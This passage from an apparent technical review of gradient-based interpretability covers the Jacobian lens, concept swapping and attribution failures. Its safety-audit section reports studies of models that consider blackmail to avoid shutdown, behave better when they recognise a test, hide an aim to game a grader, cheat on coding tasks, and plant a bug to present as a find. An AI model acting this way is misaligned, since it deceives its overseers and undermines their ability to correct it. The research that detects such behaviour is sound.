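- Freezing the attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, sometimes made the vectors more effective in interventions.
- Taking the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean made little difference.
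- Ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses, and using 1,000 brought only modest further gains.

Restricting the average to t′ = t, which counts only the effect on the current position, makes the method more like the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, points out that versions with this restriction beat the logit lens only mildly on the original paper's tests. Most of the measured advantage over the logit lens therefore comes from including effects on later tokens.

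A lens vector exists only for a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and the reader has to guess the full word. The *template lens* partly fixes this. For each of about 12,700 words, it averages the activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, then adjusts for how activations normally vary. It can read and swap concepts such as "photosynthesis" and "Tchaikovsky", but like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. The *oracle lens* trains a second model to propose whole phrases. On a transcript about blackmail, it produced "personal leverage over him". It takes much more compute and loses the simple link between a score and a derivative.

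### Swapping one concept for another

A slope describes tiny changes, so it is worth knowing whether lens vectors also predict the effect of large ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging concepts inside the model. Take the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" as the two columns of a matrix V. The coefficients c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, give the combination of the two vectors that best fits the activation. The intervention exchanges the two coefficients and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

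h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two entries of c. If the coefficients were 4 for soccer and 1 for rugby, they become 1 and 4, and the model continues from the altered activation.

In one experiment, each prompt named one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and told the model to think of an item from it and then name that item in one word. The researchers swapped the model's choice for an item that had not been among its ten most likely answers. With lens vectors, the new item became one of the five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

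To see whether any other direction for the concept would do as well, they also built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for a given concept and subtracted the mean activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into a J-space component, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. After they scaled both parts to the same size, swaps with the J-space component succeeded in 59 percent of trials and swaps with the remainder in 5 percent. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when they kept the concept's lens coefficients fixed at their original values throughout the run.

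These numbers are less surprising than they look, because a lens vector is the direction that, on average, most steeply raises the score of its word. The component therefore contains the part of the concept vector that is good at making the model say the word, and the experiment measures whether the model says it. The result does show that averaging many local slopes can find directions that still work when the change is large. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses those directions for anything besides producing words.

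Swapping an intermediate step is a better test of that. When the researchers replaced the intermediate concept "spider" with "ant" on the prompt about webs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens vector for "ant" is derived from the model's tendency to say "ant", not "6", so some later part of the model must have used the new concept to work out the number of legs. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the new answer the most likely in 70 percent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

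The vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. Arithmetic gives similar evidence, because the same number had a different effect depending on which step it replaced. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", replacing the intermediate result 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing the earlier result 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

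The division between the J-space and the rest is less clear for reasoning than for naming. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space component of a separately built concept vector changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, about as often as swapping the lens vectors did. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, but only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coefficients fixed. Most of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the J-space later on.

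The success rate of swaps also depends heavily on the subject. In a test with sixteen kinds of question, such as the capital or the language of a country, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. The count was 42 of 48 for countries and 0 of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present. Either the model does not use the J-space for small numbers, or it uses directions that the lens vectors for number words don't match.

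Two further experiments affect how a list should be read. In the first, the model read passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lists whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks but had little effect on the other two, and the model went on writing fluent Spanish. So a high-ranking word can be irrelevant to what the model is doing.

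In the second experiment, the lens made the opposite error and missed information the model had. The model continued passages whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, yet the lists contained almost no numbers, and swapping them had no effect. When the model was asked for the line width, numbers appeared in the lists and swapping them changed its answer.

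Saliency maps are criticized for similar errors, since they can highlight things that don't matter and leave out things that do, but the errors here may have different causes. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the missing numbers to processing outside the J-space. They report that heavy suppression of the J-space hardly affects tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions or judging the sentiment of a text, but makes two-step reasoning fail almost completely.

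### Use in safety audits

An auditor wants to know about things a model does not say, and the lens takes little enough compute to run on large numbers of transcripts. In one test case, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens's lists contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival". They also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as artificial.

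The researchers then removed the lens vectors for words like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from the middle layers and ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognizing the test was one reason for the good behavior, though clearly not the only one, since the model still refused in most runs.

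Nanda doubts that the experiment isolates silent recognition. Removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and a model that doesn't write "this is a test" in its reasoning may then reason differently. Banning the words from the output might have had a similar effect. He still thinks there is some real effect, because the model didn't resort to blackmail in the original runs, including those where it never mentioned a test.

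Other cases come from audits of Anthropic's models before release. Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and it left them out of its answer without explanation. At that point the lists contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model had taken the results for a *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Anthropic also discussed this episode in the Opus 4.5 system card, the model's safety report. In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before any such word was in its text.

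These examples show what the lens can find, but researchers picked them by hand. A more systematic test uses the lists to score awareness of being tested. The score is the mean log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of 100 unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the output of a *natural-language autoencoder*, a tool that describes an activation in sentences. In random pairs of one position the tool had flagged and one it had not, the flagged position had the higher score about 85 percent of the time.

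That is good agreement, but not good enough to raise alarms automatically. The tool had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would produce more than twenty false alarms for every true one. The tool is also not a reliable standard. Six of sixteen evaluations scored no higher on average than real conversations with Claude, although the score did fall on all eleven sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote them to look more realistic. Eight of those drops were significant.

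Two experiments used model organisms. In one, the model had learned to cater to the known biases of an automated grader, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and neither word appeared with the logit lens.

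The other model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks and was disposed to write malicious code. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers made its answer begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The lens often listed words such as "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", while a comparison model showed almost none. These words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before it had practiced cheating itself. They may therefore reflect the subject of its recent training documents as much as what it intended to do.

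In both experiments the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Nanda is nonetheless very impressed by the first result, because other researchers had to do considerable work to discover that model's aim. He also warns that training a model organism on a narrow subject may cause it to represent that subject all the time, which would make its hidden aim easier to detect than one acquired in some other way.

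To test the lens without a person choosing the words, Gurnee and colleagues gave it to an AI agent that had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. In four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the natural-language autoencoder. In the other two, it did worse with the J-lens, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 on a case of reward hacking and 6.0 against 9.9 on one where the model unexpectedly answered in Russian. The correct answers came from research with the autoencoder, which gave that tool an advantage.

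The paper recommends the lens as one tool among several and explicitly does not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. A well-practiced bad habit might run outside the J-space, as the line-width calculation does, and a plan might involve a concept that has no single token. A list also shows only which concepts are present, not how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. The researchers can't make sense of some lists and don't know whether those contain noise or something they fail to recognize.

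### Replications outside Anthropic

Other researchers quickly adopted the method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give it its own section, alongside the logit and tuned lenses, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses lens vectors to describe directions in words, *U-Space* (2026) uses the same averaged Jacobian to build a lens for uncertainty, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the lens can predict a hidden behavior. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examine why the average should favor meaningful words.

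Using the lens is easier than confirming what Gurnee and colleagues found with it. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used 25 prompts to fit a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The lens found intermediate concepts in multilingual questions and in text with typos, and swapping concepts changed the answers to the multilingual questions. Swapping the item the model had selected had a weak but positive effect on which item it named. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

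The replication's results were also less convincing on two-step questions, which provide some of the best evidence in the original paper. Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. In that case, swapping the countries would also partly swap the capitals. The replication therefore gives stronger support for using the lens to read concepts than for the claim that the model reasons with the lens vectors.

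The replication also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" ranked high when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

Overall, he thinks the lens will be useful for generating hypotheses, especially when a model has done something strange and nobody knows why. He expects many false positives, both from the method and from people misreading the lists, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation. He would treat a suspicious list as some evidence and look for confirmation elsewhere. Compute is unlikely to be an obstacle, since fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips, using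 only four prompts.

The J-lens did badly on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. In the early layers of the small version, the J-lens typically ranked that token thousands of places down. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly helped. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the token's typical rank about twentyfold, to around 400, but the J-lens was still far behind the logit lens.

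This failure was partly expected, because the J-lens also came last at next-token prediction on Sonnet 4.5. The test did not look for intermediate concepts, which the lens is meant to find. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, where an average over later positions should have an advantage. In the medium version, a few directions dominate the averaged Jacobian and favor punctuation and grammar over content. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ, which mixes in some of the logit lens, improved the predictions at every layer and made them slightly better than the logit lens's at layer 12.

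A lens can therefore be mathematically correct and still give poor lists on a particular model. Nanda recommends testing every newly fitted lens on questions that have known intermediate steps and that the model can answer without writing those steps down.

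## Sensitivity, contribution and the effect of a real change

The measures described so far all start from a slope, but people use them to answer different questions. An auditor may want to know how the output would respond to a tiny change in part of the input or activation (*sensitivity*), how much of the current output that part accounts for (*contribution*), or how removing or replacing it would change the output (*counterfactual effect*).

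### One function, three answers

Consider the function

f(a, b, c) = min(a + b, 10) + 3c

at a = 8, b = 8 and c = 1, where the output is 13. One could think of a and b as two strong warning signs that make a model refuse a request, with a cap of 10 on their joint effect, and of c as a weaker sign that acts separately.

| Part | Slope | Contribution | Change in output if the part becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
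| a | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| b | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| c | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The slopes of a and b are zero because their sum, 16, is above the cap. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, calculates the contributions by dividing the output of 13 among the three parts. Removing a lowers the output only to 11, because b remains, but removing both a and b lowers it to 3.

All of these numbers are correct. To nudge the output, one would adjust c. To explain why the output is so high, one would point to a and b, though a was not decisive. Gradient times input gives 0, 0 and 3, which leaves 10 of the 13 unexplained. Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient-based methods they compared match the effect of removing every possible set of features only when the model behaves linearly.

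*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. Its example is sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When both inputs are 0, the whole output of 1 comes from X₂, but only the derivative with respect to X₁ is nonzero. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) found experimentally that gradients do not necessarily pick out the features that matter for a prediction.

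Such disagreements can occur even when the scores are correct, so a perfect measure of sensitivity can still be a poor substitute for a measure of contribution. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this on a small network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate separate correct values for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Each method's scores resembled the correct values for that kind of measure. But the signed scores in the plain-gradient group, including the correct values, were almost uncorrelated with those in the gradient-times-input group, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02.

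Higgs and colleagues also note that the Lorenz system, in its raw coordinates, never reaches the all-zero state that gradient times input uses as its baseline. The J-lens uses an all-zero activation as its baseline, and a language model probably never produces one either.

Among the activation-space methods, TCAV measures sensitivity. Attribution patching uses a slope to estimate a counterfactual effect, and OpenAI's latent attribution uses one to estimate the effect of returning a feature to its average. Attribution graphs and the detached Jacobian divide an output into contributions.

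The J-lens is harder to classify. Its formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses a slope averaged over other texts, so the score does not measure the activation's contribution to the model's current output. Auditors mostly use it instead to find out which concepts an activation contains.

### The inheritance argument

The case for expecting the old failures in the new tools is short:

1. The new measures are derivatives.
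2. Saliency maps failed because they are derivatives.
3. So the new measures will fail in the same ways.

The first premise is close enough to true. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places the J-lens in a tradition of local linear approximation that includes gradient-based attribution. The other measures are all built from derivatives too, though some modify them.

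The second premise is the weak one, because the known failures have different causes.

*Saturation* occurs when the slope is near zero for something that still matters. It happens because a derivative measures only the local effect of a very small change. In the capped function, a and b have slopes of zero, although removing both lowers the output by 10. Any pointwise derivative can have this problem, wherever in the network it is taken.

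*Insensitivity to the model*, where a map barely changes when random weights replace the learned ones, has two other causes. One is multiplying the gradient by the input. A background coded as 0 then scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the object's outline stays visible. The other is a modified backward pass, as in guided backpropagation, whose maps largely trace the edges in the image. Plain gradients involve neither step, and they change when the weights change.

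*Manipulability* arises because a model's slopes can change without changing its outputs on real data. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every real example. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) then give the same output on all real data, but the first has slopes of 1 and 0 with respect to x₁ and x₂, while the second has slopes of 101 and −100. Someone who controls the training can choose either function, and no test of the outputs on real examples will reveal which one they chose.

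The second premise therefore holds for saturation but not for insensitivity to the model. It holds partly for manipulability, which concerns slopes but also requires directions along which real data don't vary, and someone or something to exploit them.

Some failures don't depend on derivatives. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on the features differently, so it applies to rankings from any method. The paper includes a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

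The sections that follow therefore judge each failure separately, by one criterion: **a failure carries over to a new measure if its cause is present there and it damages the inference that the auditor draws.**

Whether instability or saturation is a problem depends on what the user wants to know. The instability described in *The Attribution Impossibility* is a problem for a regulator who expects the same ranking from two equally accurate models, but it matters much less to an auditor who wants to know what one model does. Saturation occurs in TCAV, but a slope of zero correctly describes the effect of a tiny step. It misleads only someone who concludes that the concept has no effect.

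### The impossibility theorems

The most general results against attribution methods concern the difference between contribution and response. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines what a user can learn from attribution scores alone about how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the predicted chance of repayment, or whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on an X-ray.

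The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to every possible subset of the others.

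The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the interval the user cares about around the input, as an all-black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside that interval with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

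Suppose the user wants to distinguish two kinds of local behavior, such as rising and falling, with a test that sees only the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such test

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

where each rate is the worst case over all models of the relevant kind. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin does equally well.

An example with one feature shows why. Completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(baseline). Let the baseline be 0 and the input 3, and take two models that both return 4 at 0 and 10 at 3. Both get a score of 6, but one model's output may still be rising at 3 while the other's peaked earlier and is falling. The general proof similarly fixes the function's behavior near the input and changes the function elsewhere to give the score any chosen value.

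This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but a method could still succeed on a particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For the simple functions f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test.

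Plain gradients need separate treatment because they are not complete and use no baseline. In the example with one feature, the slope at 3 shows which model is rising. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates features to which the output responds from those to which it hardly responds. Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on the same task. How small the changes must be depends on how sharply the function bends, which the gradient doesn't measure. In the experiments, gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images.

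The theorems do not cover TCAV, plain attribution patching or the J-lens, because none of them is complete. This does little to support the J-lens, which also lacks the plain gradient's guarantee because its averaged slope may differ from the slope at the activation under study.

The detached Jacobian is closer to the methods the theorems cover, since its terms add up exactly to the output. As the toy network showed, a frozen slope can have this property and still mispredict the response to a small change. The variant of attribution patching that borrows from integrated gradients is also close to those methods, but it fares better under the criterion. If only one component moves along the path, completeness makes the score exactly equal to the effect of the patch, which is what the researcher wanted to know. The theorems are a reason not to use that score to predict the response to a small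 change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who do want to know about local behavior run the model many times on altered inputs. With enough runs this always works, provided there is a limit on how steep the model can be, but it can take a lot of computation. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the user wants to know whether a 5 percent change in them can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms.

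Another response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. In the capped function above, a and b are such a group. Removing either one alone lowers the output by 2, but removing both lowers it by 10. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also scores the network's internal units, and shows that scoring them along with the input features can satisfy both a local and an additive notion of importance.

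### Detecting a concept and changing it

Detecting a concept is a different problem from changing what the model does with it. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared directions for both in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks covered concepts such as gender, emotion, nationality and the language of a text.

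For gender, they took sentences in which the next word could be "she" or "he". They got a direction from activation values by filling in each word, subtracting one activation from the other and averaging over many sentences. To get one from gradients, they left the word out, computed the gradient of the loss for each candidate with respect to the activation just before the missing word, and averaged the differences between the two gradients. They measured detection by how well the resulting scores separated the concept from its alternatives and from neutral text. They measured intervention by how much adding the direction changed the probability of the target word, using only strengths that hardly damaged the model's general predictions.

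Activation values were best for detection and activation gradients for intervention. On average, directions from activation gradients changed the output about twice as much as those from activation values. For gender in Qwen-3.5-2B, the activation direction had a perfect detection score but moved the probability by only 2 percentage points, while the gradient direction scored 89 out of 100 and moved it by 23 points. In some cases the activation direction had the larger effect, such as for gender in Mistral-7B (38 points against 25). The advantage of activation gradients largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers at once instead of choosing the best one.

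As with the lens vectors, a gradient of a word's loss is unsurprisingly good at changing that word's probability. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the activation directions come from a position where the word is already known, while an intervention has to act at an earlier position. Drechsel and Herbold tested whether this mattered by choosing sparse autoencoder features at the earlier position, which raised the features' average effect only from 5 to 7.5 percentage points.

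A classical identity helps explain why the two kinds of direction can differ. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) applies it to language models. If the activations H follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and γ is the mean gradient of the output Y, then

cov(H, Y) = Σγ

Suppose an activation is normally distributed with two uncorrelated coordinates, whose variances are 100 and 1, and the mean gradient of the output is (1, 5). The coordinates' covariances with the output are then 100 and 5. The output varies mostly with the first coordinate because that coordinate varies so much more, but a step of the same size along the second changes the output five times as much on average. Real activations are not exactly normal, which adds a further term to the covariances.

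These results are a reason for caution about the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to detect concepts, but they are not direct evidence against it. Drechsel and Herbold's gradient methods detect a concept by scoring gradients. The J-lens instead takes the dot product of a gradient direction with an activation, which Drechsel and Herbold didn't test.

### Measuring larger changes by steering

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also change an activation by a realistic amount and observe the output. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) audit models for bias this way in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They define their score as a derivative along a concept direction, as in TCAV, but estimate it from larger changes.

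Their method first finds a steering vector for gender or race and scales it so that coefficients from −1 to 1 span the range the model normally uses. For each test case, such as a loan application with no mention of gender, it removes any amount of the concept already in the activation. It then adds the vector at eleven strengths from −1 to 1 and records the output each time. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these outputs.

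Such a line can reveal an effect that a derivative misses. In the capped function, the slope at a = 8 is zero, but a sweep that starts at a = 0 shows the output rising until a reaches 2. A fitted slope can still miss an effect. If the output is h² and steering moves h from −1 to 1, the output falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, but the fitted slope is zero. The whole curve is therefore worth examining, as Cyberey and colleagues do for one of their tasks.

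They compared the audit with the usual approach of changing the gender or race in the text. When Llama-3.1-8B judged loan applicants, describing an applicant as female instead of male lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points, while the steering score was −5.1. The comparison is rough because the score is the change per unit of steering and the two extremes are two units apart.

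The larger number could be an artifact of pushing the model into states that no text would produce. To check, Cyberey and colleagues inserted first names into the applications instead of stating a gender. With names that are almost exclusively female or male, the difference for Llama was −4.3, close to the steering score, and it shrank as they included more ambiguous names. In a model specialized in finance, stating the gender had suggested a bias in the opposite direction from steering, but using names showed a bias in the same direction as steering. Steering also had little effect on how much the model relied on other information, such as credit history.

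The evidence on race is less clear. In a task where models decide whether to convict a defendant from one quoted statement, the legal model Saul-7B had a steering score of 19.7 toward convicting Black defendants. A second steering vector, from different data and a different layer, gave a score of 4.6. Stating the defendant's race in the prompt produced a difference of 14.7 points in the opposite direction. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the model may associate dialects with race differently from the people who labeled the data, but for this task they did not run a check like the one with names. The size of a measured effect thus depends on whether the vector represents the intended concept, and its relevance to real cases may too.

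Eleven runs per test case is practical for one concept but not for every feature of a large sparse autoencoder, so auditors still need derivatives to decide what to test.

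## Saturation: when the derivative is near zero but the cause is not

Auditors who use derivatives to decide what to test will skip parts of the model whose derivatives are near zero. Saturation produces near-zero derivatives even for parts that matter.

### A flat function with two causes

The standard example has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change to either input doesn't change the output, and both slopes are zero. Gradient times input is therefore also zero for both. Yet the output at (0, 0) is 0, so the two inputs together account for the entire output of 1.

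Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) recovers this. The straight path to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The output's slope with respect to each input is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the whole change in the output.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) warned that gradient-based maps can mislead where the local gradient is zero. The two-input network comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which used it to motivate a method called DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes, measured from a reference input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the expression 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls by 2 and the max falls by 1. The ratio is 0.5, so DeepLIFT also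 gives each input 0.5.

In the same year, Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-input version, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, to justify a requirement they call *sensitivity*, which gradients violate. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out a further complication in the version with two inputs. Setting just one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other input is enough to keep it at 1. A real intervention on one part at a time therefore solves the problem of a local slope but not that of redundancy. Activation patching has the same limitation when either of two components can compensate for the other.

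The repair requires choosing a baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the output is already 1, integrated gradients assigns zero to both inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They used a black background for images of handwritten digits and the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. Higgs and colleagues note that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear what question is being asked, but that the path between two realistic states may cross states that have no physical meaning. Paths in activation space can have the same problem.

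A function can saturate without becoming perfectly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) works through a smooth example, 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

### Saturated attention

Every attention head in a transformer computes a score for each position it can read from, then turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which can saturate. If only one position's score changes, that position's weight p follows an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p).

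At a weight of 0.999, the slope is about 0.001. If a patch lowers the score by 7, a linear estimate from the slope is that the weight will fall by 0.007. It actually falls by 0.52, to about 0.48, which is roughly 75 times the estimated drop. The head read almost entirely from this position before the patch, and afterward more than half of the information it reads comes from elsewhere.

Attribution patching makes this error for *queries* and *keys*, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Kramár and colleagues looked for such errors in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by comparing the estimates with the results of actual patching. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the reference prompt asked the same about Beijing. In the largest model, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low.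 Patching many of these changed attention substantially, as one would expect if saturation caused the errors.

Their remedy is to calculate the attention step exactly and use the slope only for what comes after it. For a patched query, the estimate becomes

Î = Σ_k (a_k^patched − a_k^clean) · ∂L/∂a_k

where a_k is the head's attention weight on position k and L is the measured quantity. In the example above, the true change of 0.52 replaces the predicted 0.007. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of false negatives. But the correction covers only the first nonlinear step after the component, so saturation further on can still distort the estimate.

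Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives with a different cause, *cancellation*. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

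To disrupt the cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This considerably improved the ranks of the worst-ranked neurons. For two of the three that improved most, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. The correction helped less with averages over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompts.

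AtP*, which combines the two corrections, still missed a small minority of components. Even uncorrected attribution patching found important components with less compute than any alternative tested except its own improved versions. That is good enough for many research purposes, but an auditor has more reason to worry about the missed components, because one of them could be the one behind a rare bad behavior. To address this, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of the components left off the shortlist, which gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among those components.

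A second softmax, at the model's output, can also saturate. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the derivative is only 0.001 when p is 0.999. OpenAI's latent attribution differentiates the log-loss of a whole completion, so tokens the model was nearly certain of contribute little. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because it skips the softmax. Kramár and colleagues used log-probabilities anyway, because a logit difference depends on the choice of the second token, which may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

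Attribution graphs, with their frozen attention patterns, avoid an unreliable estimate by leaving the effect out.

### Averaging slopes between two prompts

Integrated gradients can be adapted to the connections between components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did so for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slopes at m points between a corrupted prompt and the clean one, instead of using the clean prompt alone:

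score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1..m) ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of component u on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the two prompts' token embeddings, and ∇_v is the gradient with respect to the input of component v. Five points were enough.

To evaluate the scores, they kept a small set of high-scoring connections and gave all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. A *faithfulness* of 1 means that the reduced model does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model on corrupted prompts. They tested six tasks:

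- In subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a plural verb, the connections chosen by ordinary attribution patching were completely unfaithful until the set reached 1,000. EAP-IG did much better, partly because it gave a high score to the essential connection between the embeddings and the first feedforward part.
- In naming the category of a thing, such as gems for diamonds, 2,000 connections chosen by the ordinary method reached only about half of full faithfulness. A version of EAP-IG reached all of it.
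- In naming the country for a capital, EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every size.
- In the task with John and Mary, both methods leveled off at about 0.6 when scored by the logit difference, while actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

The remaining two tasks showed smaller differences. EAP-IG equaled or beat the ordinary method on all six tasks, so slopes near zero probably cause attribution patching to miss some important connections.

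However, EAP-IG's averaged slopes did not consistently estimate the effect of each patch more accurately than the ordinary method. They correlated better with the true effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but both methods had large errors. The ordinary method matched the true ranking better over the full list of connections, while EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50, which matter most for the reduced model. The errors may be partly due to the path changing the whole prompt at once and not just the patched component.

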